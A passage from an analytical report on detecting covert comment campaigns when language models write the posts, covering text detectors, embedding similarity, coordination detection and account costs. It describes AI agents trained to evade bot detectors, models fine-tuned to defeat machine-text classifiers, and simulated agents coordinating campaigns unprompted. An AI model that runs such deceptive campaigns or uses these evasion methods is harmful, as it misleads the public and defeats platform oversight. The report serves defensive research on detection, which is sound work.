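Chen and colleagues noticed two other habits in hurried posters. Some contradicted themselves, which the researchers attributed to being "paid to post without any personal emotion" and not checking what they wrote. Others tried to raise their comment count by copying an existing comment and posting it as a reply to something unrelated. The researchers couldn't use either habit in their detector because programs at the time couldn't interpret the meaning of the comments.

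A current language model could search an account's comments for both habits. It also mostly avoids them when writing, if it has the thread. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) gave two models real discussions from Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages, along with a description of a user who had taken part, and had the models reply where that user had replied. Only about 0.2 per cent of the replies contained traces of the instructions. The researchers did not score how well the replies fitted the discussion, but every detector they tried did worse when the models had also seen how the user responded in similar conversations.

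Comments from the same account can still contradict each other when a language model writes them. If each comment comes from a separate request and nobody records the account's earlier claims, the account may claim to be a mother of two on Monday and a student on Friday. The commercial persona service that Anthropic described kept its characters consistent, so the usefulness of this signal now depends on how careful the operator is.

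Generated accounts may even stay on topic more than real people do. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation in which a model played 100 real Telegram channels. In June 2025, 55 per cent of the simulated messages concerned the Gaza and Iran conflicts, against 38 per cent of the real ones, although the researchers had matched the examples they gave the model to each channel's usual mix of topics. The simulation did not test whether comment threads show the same difference, and an operator who noticed it could instruct the model to add some off-topic chat.

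### Tone

If a water army's managers dictate only the mood of its comments, as Jiang and colleagues say, then using a language model does not remove sentiment as a signal. A manager can give the model the same instruction that once went to a hundred students, and the comments' sentiment scores will still reflect it. The signal also has the same weakness as before, since fans and patriots write in the same tone without being paid.

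A language model gives an operator finer control over how strongly each comment expresses the ordered feeling. Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, had a model write short posts about earthquakes, hurricanes and other disasters from lists of facts, then rewrite each post to express fear, sadness, anger or hope without changing the facts. An operator could use similar instructions to produce a believable mixture of mostly warm comments, some neutral remarks and an occasional complaint. A detector that looks for extremely high or low scores, as Jiang and colleagues proposed, would then find little.

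The average sentiment of the comments is harder to disguise. A campaign to make a thread look favourable needs comments that are favourable on balance, so hiding that completely would defeat its purpose. But a campaign to spread a factual claim or fill the top of a comment section can work in any tone.

### Shared meaning

However freely a model rewords a comment, the comment still has to make the client's point. Researchers compare meaning with text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program calculates for a whole comment, much as Word2Vec does for a single word. The program learns from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing, and adjusts its calculation until such pairs get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine. To calculate it, a program multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the lists:

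similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + ...) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + ...) × √(b₁² + b₂² + ...))

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the original drama comment becomes (4, 3, 0), the fresh wording becomes (3, 4, 0) and a complaint about subscription fees becomes (0, 3, 4). Each has a Euclidean length of 5. The original and the fresh wording have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, although they share only two content words. The original and the complaint have a similarity of 9/25, or 0.36.

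Antonakaki and Ioannidis treated two posts as matching if they scored at least 0.85 and appeared within six hours of each other. They measured the tie between each pair of channels by dividing the number of matches by the square root of the product of the channels' post counts. A channel's suspicion score was the sum of its five strongest ties. This method found campaigns almost perfectly when each fake channel pushed the claim four times a day, even if half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

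Detection mostly failed when each campaign channel pushed a vague rumour only once a day. On average, the ten channels ranked most suspicious included one from the campaign when its channels paraphrased the rumour, and fewer than one when each restated it in its own voice.

A rough calculation explains the difference, assuming that every campaign post matches one post on each of the other fake channels and nothing else matches. Each fake channel also published ten cover posts a day. At four campaign posts a day, each tie is 4/14, and the five ties add up to a score of 1.43. At one a day, each tie is 1/11 and the score is 0.45. In a sample week, the median real channel scored 0.14, but one in ten scored 0.44 or more. A campaign that posts once a day therefore scores about the same as the most repetitive tenth of real channels.

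Those ordinary channels were similar because they relayed the same news agencies or shared an outlook. To catch 80 per cent of the fake channels in the quiet campaign with individual voices, the program had to flag 17 per cent of the real ones. It wrongly flagged about 30 per cent of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 2 per cent of the Palestinian and Arab ones, although some of these groups were small.

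Weibo's comment threads would probably be harder still. Fans who have watched the same crying scene write about it, and many people thank the same martyrs at Qingming. An embedding places sincere and assigned tributes close together because their meanings are similar. High similarity shows only that commenters agree, as they usually do under a star's post. An analyst would need to know how much agreement the topic normally produces, or have evidence about when the accounts posted and how they are connected.

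### Testing machine-text detectors on short posts

A machine-text detector avoids the problem of agreement by testing whether a model wrote the text. Some detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because generated text tends to be more predictable than human text. Others are trained classifiers, and a general language model can also be prompted to classify the text.

Macko and colleagues tested 17 detectors on posts in 22 languages from five platforms. Their generated posts were paraphrases of real ones, which a real campaign would probably not use. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) had models write English tweets that took a given side on one of eleven disputed subjects, such as Brexit or abortion. They then repeated the test with models they had fine-tuned, meaning given a little extra training, to match the style of ordinary tweets.

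The table gives areas under the ROC curve, except for Dawkins and colleagues, who report accuracy on balanced data. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both measures.

| Test | Best detector trained on similar examples | Detectors without such training |
|---|---|---|
| Macko and colleagues, paraphrased posts | 0.98 | at most 0.76 |
| Dawkins and colleagues, GPT-4o | 0.999 | 0.38 to 0.95 |
| Dawkins and colleagues, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.49 to 0.52 |
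| Trokhymovych and colleagues, imitated users | 0.97 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Zhou and Zhan, disaster posts | 0.82 | 0.40 to 0.52 |

The middle column assumes that the defender has examples from the operator's own model, written in the same way. Defenders rarely do, and close substitutes don't work well. Dawkins and colleagues found that detectors trained on a model's ordinary output were at most 56 per cent accurate on the fine-tuned versions. Even training on a sibling model with the same kind of fine-tuning lowered accuracy, in one case from 86 to 78 per cent. People did no better in a study with 250 participants, who were 61 per cent accurate on tweets from the ordinary GPT-4o and 54 per cent accurate on tweets from the fine-tuned one.

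Zhou and Zhan's 0.82 is also less impressive than it looks. They trained a second classifier on only seven surface features, including hashtags, links, em dashes and length, and it scored 0.78 at telling the original human posts from the factual generated ones. When they stripped such features from the posts, the main detector's score on the same comparison fell from 0.73 to 0.59. The detector had mostly learned incidental differences in how the two sets of posts were laid out.

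Much of the difficulty comes from short messages. The best detector that Trokhymovych and colleagues trained scored 0.92 on messages of up to 50 characters and 0.99 on those above 150. Combining several messages from one account can make up for their short length. On tweets from real bots that had given themselves away, one of their detectors scored 0.72 for single messages and about 0.97 when it averaged 20 messages per account.

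If the scores of human and generated messages form two bell curves of equal width, an area under the ROC curve of 0.72 means that their centres are 0.82 standard deviations apart. Averaging the scores of *n* independent messages multiplies that distance by √*n*, so 20 messages should give an area above 0.99. The measured area of 0.97 is what about ten independent messages would give, presumably because messages from one account share quirks. Zhanggong's 202 exclusive Weibo accounts averaged about three posts each in the leaked emails, and three independent messages would give an area of only 0.84.

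The newest results are much better, but they concern long texts. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked current models who had written each of some 36,000 essays, stories, news articles and other documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97 per cent of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts as AI-generated. Models from 2024 had done badly, and scores rose closely with a model's general ability.

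Even if only 1 per cent of comments were AI-generated, a detector with 97 per cent recall and a 0.01 per cent false alarm rate would have 99 per cent precision. Zhou and Zhan's trained detector, with 28 per cent recall and a 1.7 per cent false alarm rate, would have 14 per cent precision on the same comments. But the 97 and 0.01 per cent rates were measured on documents averaging 751 words, and they might not hold for Weibo comments, which may have only ten.

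Short texts may carry more information than the older detectors could use. Desai and colleagues also found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the username behind 69 per cent of comments by very active Reddit users. However, it relied on what it had learned about those people in training, and it would have no such knowledge of a new account. The tests with weak results on short posts used much smaller models as judges, so testing the strongest current models on short comments could give better or worse results.

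### Chinese comments

There is less evidence on detecting generated text in Chinese than in English, and the results are mostly worse. *EnsemJudge* (2026), which describes the winning system in a 2025 contest to detect generated Chinese text, notes that most detection research covers English. Macko and colleagues included 3,480 Chinese texts in their test, but none came from Weibo. Detectors based on predictability scored 0.74 to 0.79 on these texts. A classifier built for Chinese scored 0.81, compared with 0.90 on English.

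In the test by Trokhymovych and colleagues, which covered 17 languages, the best detector also did worst on Chinese. It scored 0.73 there and at least 0.93 on every other language. A detector they had trained on the data from Macko and colleagues scored 0.44 on Chinese, worse than guessing. They do not explain the gap, but they warn that some of the "human" messages from Telegram may have come from automated accounts. If the Chinese discussions had more of these, even a good detector would appear to make mistakes.

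Desai and colleagues left all non-English texts out of their false-alarm measurement because they suspected that machine translation had affected some of them, so their near-zero error rate does not cover Chinese. Their experiment on naming the company behind a generated text is more relevant to Chinese operations. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 per cent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but no model tested exceeded 35 per cent for texts from eight other developers. The models usually mistook the Chinese model Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT, so an analyst who relied on them could easily attribute a Chinese office's comments to an American product.

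*MAGA-Bench* (2026), a collection of human-written and AI-generated texts for testing detectors, includes Weibo comments. Neither that collection nor the one Li and Zhang used consists of comments from a known covert campaign.

### Do generated posts show less feeling?

Emotional words were the most useful stylistic clue in Li and Zhang's classifier. If models and people express emotion differently, sentiment could help identify machine-written text, even though it failed to identify paid commenters.

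The main evidence comes from *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had nine openly available models write one-sentence replies imitating particular users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, then trained a classifier to tell these from real replies. When the models had only a description of each user, the classifier was at least 85 per cent accurate against every model. Better prompts and a choice among 20 candidate replies lowered its accuracy, but the researchers could still identify generated text 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

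Some of the remaining differences were emotional. A score for how abusive a reply was helped separate human from generated text on X, Bluesky and Reddit, and after the improvements it mattered relatively more on X and Reddit. Words for positive emotion still differed on X and Bluesky, and words for negative emotion on Reddit. Pagan and colleagues measured the text directly because, they say, human readers often miss such cues. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) instead asked people to pick out the human conversation.

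The gap appears to be narrower than those findings suggest, and the operator can control much of it. In the same study, the number of word categories that commonly differed on X fell from between 15 and 20 to seven, and only three of the nine models still showed any difference. Dawkins and colleagues compared tweets on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 or −1 means a complete difference. GPT-4o used slightly less offensive language than people (−0.11) and far more emoji (0.92). After fine-tuning, these differences shrank to 0.02 and 0.05. Small changes to a text can also affect detectors. When Zhou and Zhan tested rewritten disaster posts, detectors flagged the emotional versions less often than the plain ones in all six combinations of method and model with separate figures, and about half as often on average, although a model had written both. The detectors caught very few posts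 of either kind.

All but one of the models in the study by Pagan and colleagues were also small, and all date from 2025 or earlier. The large model did no better than its small relatives, so size did not matter. The models that had not been trained to follow instructions were generally the hardest to detect. This suggests that the missing rudeness comes partly from the training that makes a model a polite assistant. If so, it is a product decision that could change with the next release or prompt.

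Pagan and colleagues found that the replies that were hardest to detect were also less like what the real person had said. This trade-off gives a defender little help, because they measured closeness to one particular human reply, which an operator doesn't need to match. The operator needs a plausible comment that makes the client's point, and a model can write one without guessing what anyone else would have said.

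A more serious objection is that a campaign may ask for comments that are polite and warm, as sincere ones often are. Zhanggong's commenters mostly cheered, and sincere people who thank martyrs or praise an actress aren't abusive either. A detector that took politeness and steady warmth as signs of a machine would flag these people, for the same reason that Jiang and colleagues' approach did. Emotional differences might help more in a quarrel, where people swear and a model left to its defaults may not, unless the people are being ironic.

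For these reasons, a lack of feeling is at best a weak and temporary sign that a comment was machine-written. It may work against careless operators who use a model without customizing it, and there will be some.

### When ordinary users write with AI

Even a detector that identified machine-written comments without error could not tell which comments were paid for, because sincere people also use models to write. Zhou and Zhan give the example of a disaster victim who has a model correct or translate a call for help. Dawkins and colleagues point out that such help is valuable to people who are not fluent in the language of a discussion, and that detectors may wrongly accuse some groups more than others. They recommend treating machine authorship as one piece of evidence among several.

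A machine-text detector becomes less useful as more ordinary comments are written with a model's help. Suppose 1 per cent of comments belong to a campaign that uses a model for everything, and 10 per cent of the other comments were written with a model's help. A perfect detector would then flag 9.9 ordinary comments for every 1 from the campaign, a precision of about 9 per cent. If only 1 per cent of ordinary comments involved a model, precision would be about 50 per cent. The detector would also miss everything officials write by hand, which as far as anyone can tell includes every post in the leaked emails.

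The definition of machine-written text is also unclear. Many of the collections that Desai and colleagues used apply the label to any human text that has passed through a model, and in the lightest case the model had changed only about 2 per cent of the words. The commercial detector Pangram applies it only above a certain amount of editing. Neither definition distinguishes an official who types an opinion and has a model polish it from a pensioner who does the same.

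Widespread use of language models would also weaken the search for shared meaning. In the simulation by Antonakaki and Ioannidis, where one model wrote for all the ordinary channels, the median channel's suspicion score rose from 0.14 to 6.1 before anyone added a campaign. The similarity program, which had found the equivalent campaign perfectly among real channels, scored about 0.6. Part of that drop came from the fake channels' larger number of cover posts, but most of it occurred because the ordinary channels already looked coordinated. Some ordinary channels also adopted the campaign's claims after seeing them, and the program flagged most of those channels too. The effect on Weibo should be smaller because people there use several models and have their own opinions.

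## Which signals outside the text remain?

A language model can vary the wording of its comments, but each one still appears under a particular post, at a particular time, from a particular account. Coordination detection can also use these records. The 2015 search for state commenters by Yang and colleagues looked only for shared wording, which a language model can remove. The two rules King and colleagues applied ignored wording but judged each account separately, whereas newer methods compare what many accounts do.

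### Linking accounts by their actions

Most versions of the method have four steps.

1. List what each account did and when, such as which posts it commented on or which links it shared.
2. Link two accounts whenever both did the same thing within a short time.
3. Estimate how often independent users would match by chance, and drop the links that chance could explain.
4. Keep the groups in which nearly every account has a link to every other.

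Suppose five accounts commented on some of the same Weibo posts in one day. A county government published three of the posts, about a road, a clinic and a school. The other two were a film trailer and a football result.

| Account | Road | Clinic | School | Trailer | Football |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:02 | 14:10 | 16:31 | | |
| B | 9:05 | 14:12 | 16:36 | 20:00 | |
| C | 9:09 | 14:17 | 16:33 | | |
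| D | 12:40 | | | 20:04 | 21:00 |
| E | | | 19:20 | 20:45 | 21:03 |

With a limit of ten minutes, A, B and C all match one another on the three county posts. B and D match once, on the trailer, and D and E match once, on the football result.

If each post collects comments evenly over 12 hours, two people commenting independently on the same post will do so within ten minutes of each other about 2.76 per cent of the time. The probability that A and B would match by chance on all three county posts is 0.0276 cubed, or about 1 in 48,000. B and D commented on two of the same posts, so they had about a 1 in 18 chance of matching at least once. A program would therefore drop the links to D and E and keep A, B and C as a group.

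A match with odds of 1 in 48,000 is weaker evidence when many accounts are compared. If 1,000 independent people had commented on all three county posts, they would form 499,500 pairs, and about ten of those pairs would match every time by luck. A program that searches a whole platform needs a much stricter limit than one that checks five accounts.

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues turned this idea into a general method that works with any behaviour accounts can share, in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020). In five case studies on Twitter, they found groups through identities, images, hashtag sequences, retweets or timing. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes one application, which linked accounts that retweeted the same post within ten seconds of its publication and found groups spreading propaganda against the White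 Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation.

Luceri and colleagues later combined several kinds of behaviour by linking any two accounts that match on at least one of them, then ranking accounts by how central they are in the resulting network. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, object that this accepts too many links. In their data, the combined networks contained at least 60 per cent of all possible links, so an account's centrality was not very informative.

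### Tests on exposed campaigns

Between 2018 and 2021, Twitter published archives of accounts it had suspended for taking part in state-backed influence operations. Researchers matched 26 of these campaigns with ordinary accounts that had posted on the same topics, and two recent studies use that collection.

Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, replaced the fixed time limit with a weight that shrinks as the gap between two actions grows:

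weight = e^(−*β*Δ*t*) / (*n* − 1)

Here Δ*t* is the gap, *n* is the number of accounts that did the same thing, and *β* sets how fast the weight shrinks as the gap grows. The program adds up the weights for everything two accounts have in common. With a *β* of 0.1 per minute, A and B in the example score 0.86, and B and D score 0.34. Dividing by *n* − 1 gives popular actions less weight. If 1,001 people had commented on the road post, the match between A and B there would add 0.0007 to their score instead of 0.25.

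Iannucci and colleagues also keep separate networks for retweets, hashtags, mentions and links, and search for groups that hold together across them. An operator therefore can't hide a shared set of hashtags by adding random retweets. Among 20 methods, theirs had the best average rank on a precision measure they designed, while the ten-second retweet rule came next to last. Across all six measures, theirs came second to a simpler method that looks for accounts mentioning the same users at about the same time. These ranks only compare the methods with one another, so even the top-ranked method could find few accounts.

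Pote and colleagues give a better idea of how well such methods work. They added evidence about the software that accounts posted with. Outside apps post to Twitter through its application programming interface (API), and each post used to carry the name of the app that sent it.

To estimate how alike accounts would be by chance, the researchers shuffled the links between accounts and apps 1,000 times, keeping the number of apps per account and accounts per app the same. They kept the connection between two accounts only if the accounts were more alike in the real data than in nearly all the shuffles. They did the same for hashtags, web links, retweeted users, retweeted posts and posting times. Each account's score was the largest number of behaviours on which it matched any one other account.

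The median area under the ROC curve across the 26 campaigns was 0.56 without the apps and 0.64 with them. Even at 0.64, the program would rank an ordinary account above a campaign account more than a third of the time. In ten of the campaigns, the operation's accounts did not score significantly higher than ordinary ones.

Investigators can learn more about individual operations from the apps. Across 43 archives, Pote and colleagues found 48 apps whose names consisted of "erased" and a number, and accounts from operations in ten countries had used the same one. They think a company rented out the software. The names could instead be placeholders that Twitter gave to deleted apps, but even then, accounts in unrelated operations would have shared an app. In another group, 12 accounts used five apps, and activity on four of the apps rose and fell in the same hours. The accounts only retweeted,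 mixing established newspapers with fake local news outlets.

Operators also tried to disguise this evidence. Some apps had names like "Twitter for I phone 0", and one name had a Greek letter in place of an identical-looking Latin O.

### Can AI agents vary their behaviour as easily as their wording?

The campaigns in those archives predate ChatGPT. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes an early network of Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT. Botometer, a detector that scores each account separately on more than 1,000 features, rated them as human-like. But the accounts often linked to the same websites, pushed similar hashtags and interacted with one another, so a program that compared accounts could have found them.

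Antonakaki and Ioannidis cite BotSim, a simulated network of bots run by a language model, as evidence that detectors trained on older collections lose accuracy on such accounts. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) reports 72.7 per cent accuracy on BotSim's accounts, compared with F1 scores of 85 to 95 per cent on older collections. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, so the size of the drop is approximate. On the study's own network of bots, which had more realistic connections, accuracy fell to 61.9 per cent, even though a very small language model ran the accounts.

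Those detectors classify individual accounts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested coordination detection on Telegram and also varied when the AI-run channels posted. One program looked for pairs of channels that posted in the same two-minute periods more often than their activity would predict. It scored 0.95 to 0.97 when the whole campaign posted within five minutes, but 0.42 to 0.54, or about chance, when the operator spread the posts over six hours. Another program, which looked for shared links, worked perfectly when the posts carried one but couldn't detect the campaign otherwise.

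An operator who wants to plant a rumour loses nothing by spreading out the posts. But a state commenter trying to "hog the seats on the Internet sofa", the official manuals' phrase for getting in the first comments, can't wait six hours after a news article appears. Timing should therefore remain a better clue in comment threads than in the Telegram test, at least for campaigns that want their comments at the top of the page.

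#### Agents without instructions to hide

Language models do not vary their behaviour well on their own. In TeleTwin, Antonakaki and Ioannidis's simulation of Telegram, small changes to the model's instructions moved the share of forwarded messages between 2 and 24 per cent, when the real share was about 10 per cent. Telling the model what share to aim for did not help, so they had to let an ordinary program set the rate and leave only the choice of messages to the model.

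The simulated channels still forwarded the same messages too often. Of the messages that any simulated channel forwarded, 3.2 per cent reached at least four channels, compared with 1.1 per cent on the real Telegram. An operator could copy the researchers' solution for timing, since a random-number generator is enough to schedule comments. It is harder to stop many copies of one model from picking the same things.

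*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 50 AI agents on a simulated social network could coordinate without human direction. Ten were told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users. In one version the ten knew only their goal, in another they also knew who their teammates were, and in the last they met every five rounds to agree on a strategy.

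| Measure | Goal only | Known teammates | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | not applicable |
| Similarity in what they re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity in wording (0 to 1) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |

If the agents had picked others at random, about 18 per cent of their re-shares would have gone to teammates. The campaign agents formed a dense group without anyone telling them to, and knowing their teammates' names had nearly the same effect as holding regular meetings. Coordination detectors look for the strategies these agents agreed on, such as boosting posts that had already done well and repeating key phrases.

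Orlando and colleagues rightly present this as a warning about campaigns that organise themselves. It is also good news for detection, though nobody had told these agents to avoid being caught.

#### Agents trained to evade

In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained agents to avoid detection. Using 12 campaigns archived by Twitter, the agents learned how real operators post. For each post, an agent chose the emotion, whether to write or retweet, and how long to wait. The researchers rewarded some agents for escaping a detector, some for attracting reactions and some for both, while the detector kept learning.

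Agents that learned to evade detection waited longer between posts and retweeted less, as ordinary users do. Against a fixed detector, the share that survived to the end was 32 percentage points higher among the best of these agents than among agents that only copied the archived accounts. Agents can therefore vary their timing and behaviour easily enough when the detector does not change.

Agents that sought reactions became easier to catch. The most successful learned to retweet emotional posts about once a minute, while the copied accounts waited about ten minutes. The archived campaigns had been caught doing much the same thing. The fixed detector's score against these agents rose from 0.73 to 0.92. A program predicted the reactions, so the experiment does not show that real people would respond.

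Reach and hiding only partly conflict. Agents that practised evasion before pursuing both goals gave up 3 of their 32 points, while two other kinds of agent gave up 12 points each.

The detector trained against evasive agents missed 15 per cent of them, compared with 43 per cent for one trained only on the archives. When new agents spent 100 rounds learning to evade it, it still missed only 18 to 23 per cent. But it flagged 10 per cent of ordinary accounts. If 1 per cent of accounts belonged to a campaign, only about 8 per cent of the accounts it flagged would belong to it.

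The detectors also transferred poorly between countries. Three common designs scored an F1 of 0.84 to 0.92 on the state operation they had been trained on, but only 0.52 to 0.55, little better than guessing, on another state's. A detector trained on Russian or Iranian campaigns may therefore be of little use against Chinese ones, let alone against county offices on Weibo.

#### Habits other than timing

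Besides its timing, the sequence of an account's actions can help identify it. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) studied 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts, among about 12,000 ordinary ones. They described each user only by a sequence of actions, such as starting a thread or replying. This method identified the Russian accounts with an F1 of 94.9 per cent, compared with 91.2 per cent for a program that used the text of their posts. With only three actions per account, the scores were 91.4 and 74.2 per cent.

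The Russian accounts started threads or commented on the opening post, and rarely replied to anyone else. Chen and colleagues noticed the same reluctance in suspected paid posters in 2011. People wrote the Russian posts between 2015 and 2018, and replying takes a hurried person more effort than making an announcement. A language model can read a thread and answer it with little extra effort, so this habit probably comes from human labour and may disappear when models write the posts.

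Schneider and colleagues also replaced some of each user's actions with random ones. Replacing 40 per cent lowered the score of their simplest method only from 94.4 to 90.9. So the method can cope with random changes, but an operator who imitates ordinary users would be harder to find. The researchers found that 18 of the 99 Russian accounts already behaved much like ordinary users.

### What an operator still has to buy

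A language model makes the text almost free, but each comment still needs an account, which usually requires a phone number, a device and a network address. Platforms send a code by text message to confirm that a new user has a phone, and vendors sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. The University of Cambridge has tracked the price of these numbers since 2024. Its price index covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025).

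The table combines the price of verified accounts in the Jinzhong police case with figures from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, which summarises the study.

| Purchase | Price |
|---|---|
| One code for X or Instagram, world average | $0.10 |
| One code for Telegram | $0.89 |
| One code for WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| One code for a British number, average platform | $0.10 |
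| One code for an American number, average platform | $0.26 |
| One code for a Japanese number, average platform | $4.93 |
| 200 fake comments on a typical post, 2022 study | about €10 |
| One account on an unnamed Chinese platform, Jinzhong case | 20 to 50 yuan |

Buying a verification code does not guarantee a working account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American accounts on Facebook, one vendor's codes worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number. Platforms have learned to block cheap virtual numbers, but a number from a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's.

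The Chinese price is roughly 3 to 7 dollars, many times the cost of a code for X, but it bought a finished account that had usually passed a real-name check. If the Jinzhong suspects bought all of their 7,800 or so verified accounts at that price, they spent between 156,000 and 390,000 yuan, or 10 to 24 per cent of the 1.6 million yuan the accounts brought in.

These prices give operators a reason to use each account many times. A 20-yuan account used for one comment would cost at least 40 times what a hired poster earned for a comment in 2011. The sellers of 200 comments were probably reusing accounts, because they charged about 5 cents a comment, less than the average price of one code for X. An account used in ten campaigns has commented on the same posts as the other accounts in each, and coordination detection depends on such overlaps.

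Sharing phones and SIM cards saves money in the same way. *Identity Amortization* (2026) calculates the saving from older published prices for Google accounts. A code cost 14 cents and verified one account, while a SIM card cost up to 42 cents and could verify about five. At 42 cents, a card shared by five accounts costs 8.4 cents per account, and it is cheaper than codes once it verifies at least four. But the platform can see that the accounts share a number. In the data behind the calculation, 58 per cent of abusive accounts belonged to phone clusters of five or more.

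Shared devices and shared addresses can both link accounts. The two suspects in Shanghai ran about 500 accounts on each machine, which is cheap but ties those accounts together. A proxy can give each account its own apparent address, at extra cost. An operator can hide the links by buying more devices and proxies, so the defence is to make that expensive. Outside researchers can see only the effects of the sharing, such as accounts going quiet together.

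#### Paying for a place

The Cambridge researchers also compared prices in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The price of codes rose by an average of 12 per cent for Telegram and 15 per cent for WhatsApp, but they found no link between prices and elections on platforms such as Facebook. A possible explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts show a phone number, which reveals a country, so operators need local accounts there but can use accounts from anywhere on Facebook. If so, showing where an account comes from makes deception more expensive, although the researchers add that many vendors also sell ways around such labels.

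#### Paying for an audience

An audience is the hardest thing to buy in bulk, and it probably mattered more than the text for the Rybar-linked posts. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) measured how well coordinated accounts were placed to spread posts. In tweets about the 2019 British election, these accounts had little influence compared with the same number of accounts in the best positions. Results varied widely across 19 networks from state-backed operations, and several operations matched or outperformed the most central accounts.

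Those last results come from simulated spreading on real retweet networks, so they estimate potential reach, not actual readership. They matter less for Weibo, because someone who comments under a star's post can reach the star's audience without needing followers of their own.

### What X's location display revealed

In November 2025 X began to show the country or region where it believes each account operates. CBS News reported that users soon found popular accounts supporting President Trump that were based in South Asia, Africa and Eastern Europe. One account with more than 580,000 followers gave its location as "Mar A Lago", the president's Florida estate, but X placed it in Eastern Europe outside the EU.

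The displayed location can be wrong because some internet providers route traffic through another country without telling the user, and anyone can do the same deliberately with a virtual private network (VPN). The accusations could be wrong too. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found people circulating fake screenshots that placed real Americans abroad.

A false location also doesn't show that a government is involved. Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (2025) notes that X shares revenue with large creators, which would be a sufficient motive. A researcher quoted by CBS News thought money was the main motive for the most visible accounts.

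Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, studied 8,200 accounts that claimed to be in the United States and mentioned American politics in their profiles. X's location display contradicted the claim for half of them. Before X introduced the display, the accounts with contradicted claims had posted more scams, cryptocurrency promotion and misleading content than the others, but they leaned no further left or right. Chuai and colleagues conclude that these accounts resemble cross-border fraud at least as much as foreign political influence.

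After the change, the accounts with contradicted locations cut their posting by 13.1 per cent relative to the others. The drop was 29.2 per cent for accounts in Africa and 24.4 per cent for those in Asia, but accounts in Europe showed no measurable change. Some people in Europe had probably simply moved there and had nothing to hide. On average, posts by the accounts with contradicted locations drew as many reposts and replies as before. Readers may not have noticed the locations, because X shows them on a separate profile page, whereas Weibo shows them beside each comment.

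Displaying account locations discourages some people from lying about where they are. It also gives investigators another account signal, but thousands of fraudsters and some emigrants produce the same signal as a state operation would.

### When sincere people act together

Coordination detection finds people who act together, and many of them are unpaid. The five-account example assumed that comments arrive evenly over 12 hours. If the three posts instead came from a film star whose fans get an alert and all comment within the first hour, two independent fans would comment within ten minutes of each other about 31 per cent of the time. They would match on all three posts about one time in 35, instead of one in 48,000. Among 1,000 such fans, about 14,000 pairs would match on all three posts.

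Comparing with chance removes only part of this problem. The shuffles that Pote and colleagues used control for how active each account is and how popular each app or hashtag is, but not for shared interests. Two fans of the same singer will therefore share more hashtags than the shuffles predict. A fairer comparison would be with other fans of that singer, if a researcher could find enough who were certainly unpaid.

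Breaking news has a similar effect. In the Telegram data that Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected, one forward in ten came within about two minutes of the original, without any coordination. They also searched for channels that posted nearly the same words within six hours during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. At the setting that caught 80 per cent of the planted campaign, the search wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5 per cent) and 8 per cent of the Palestinian and Arab ones. Channels that covered the same attacks from the same official statements looked like a campaign.

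Activists are a harder case because they do coordinate. Members of a campaign group may agree to post one hashtag at eight in the evening, and a detector that flags them as coordinated is correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that they were paid or were hiding who organised them. Communist Youth League volunteers would look the same in the data as activists or a water army.

Some methods label accounts as coordinated even when none are. Di Marco and colleagues label an account in their British election data as coordinated if it belongs to one of the most similar 1 per cent of pairs, and every collection has a most similar 1 per cent. They note that this captures similar behaviour, not deception, and that viral trends produce it too.

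A single episode is seldom enough to distinguish a fan club from a hired group, but a longer record might be. Hired accounts change subject together when the client changes, whereas one star's fans should have little reason to praise a county's roads as a group on Tuesday and attack a camera company on Thursday. This pattern comes from working for different clients, so it should persist when language models write the comments. Detecting it requires months of data on each account, though, and disposable accounts leave no such record.

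### The data that researchers have lost

Twitter's archives were the main source of ground truth for this research, but the platform no longer provides them. Pote and colleagues worked from copies. X has also removed the name of the app used to post from its data and charges researchers very high prices for access, so nobody outside the company can repeat Pote and colleagues' study on current posts. Bolsover and Howard could still check which software Weibo's most active commenters used in 2017. Telegram, where Antonakaki and Ioannidis built their test, has never published the accounts it removes.

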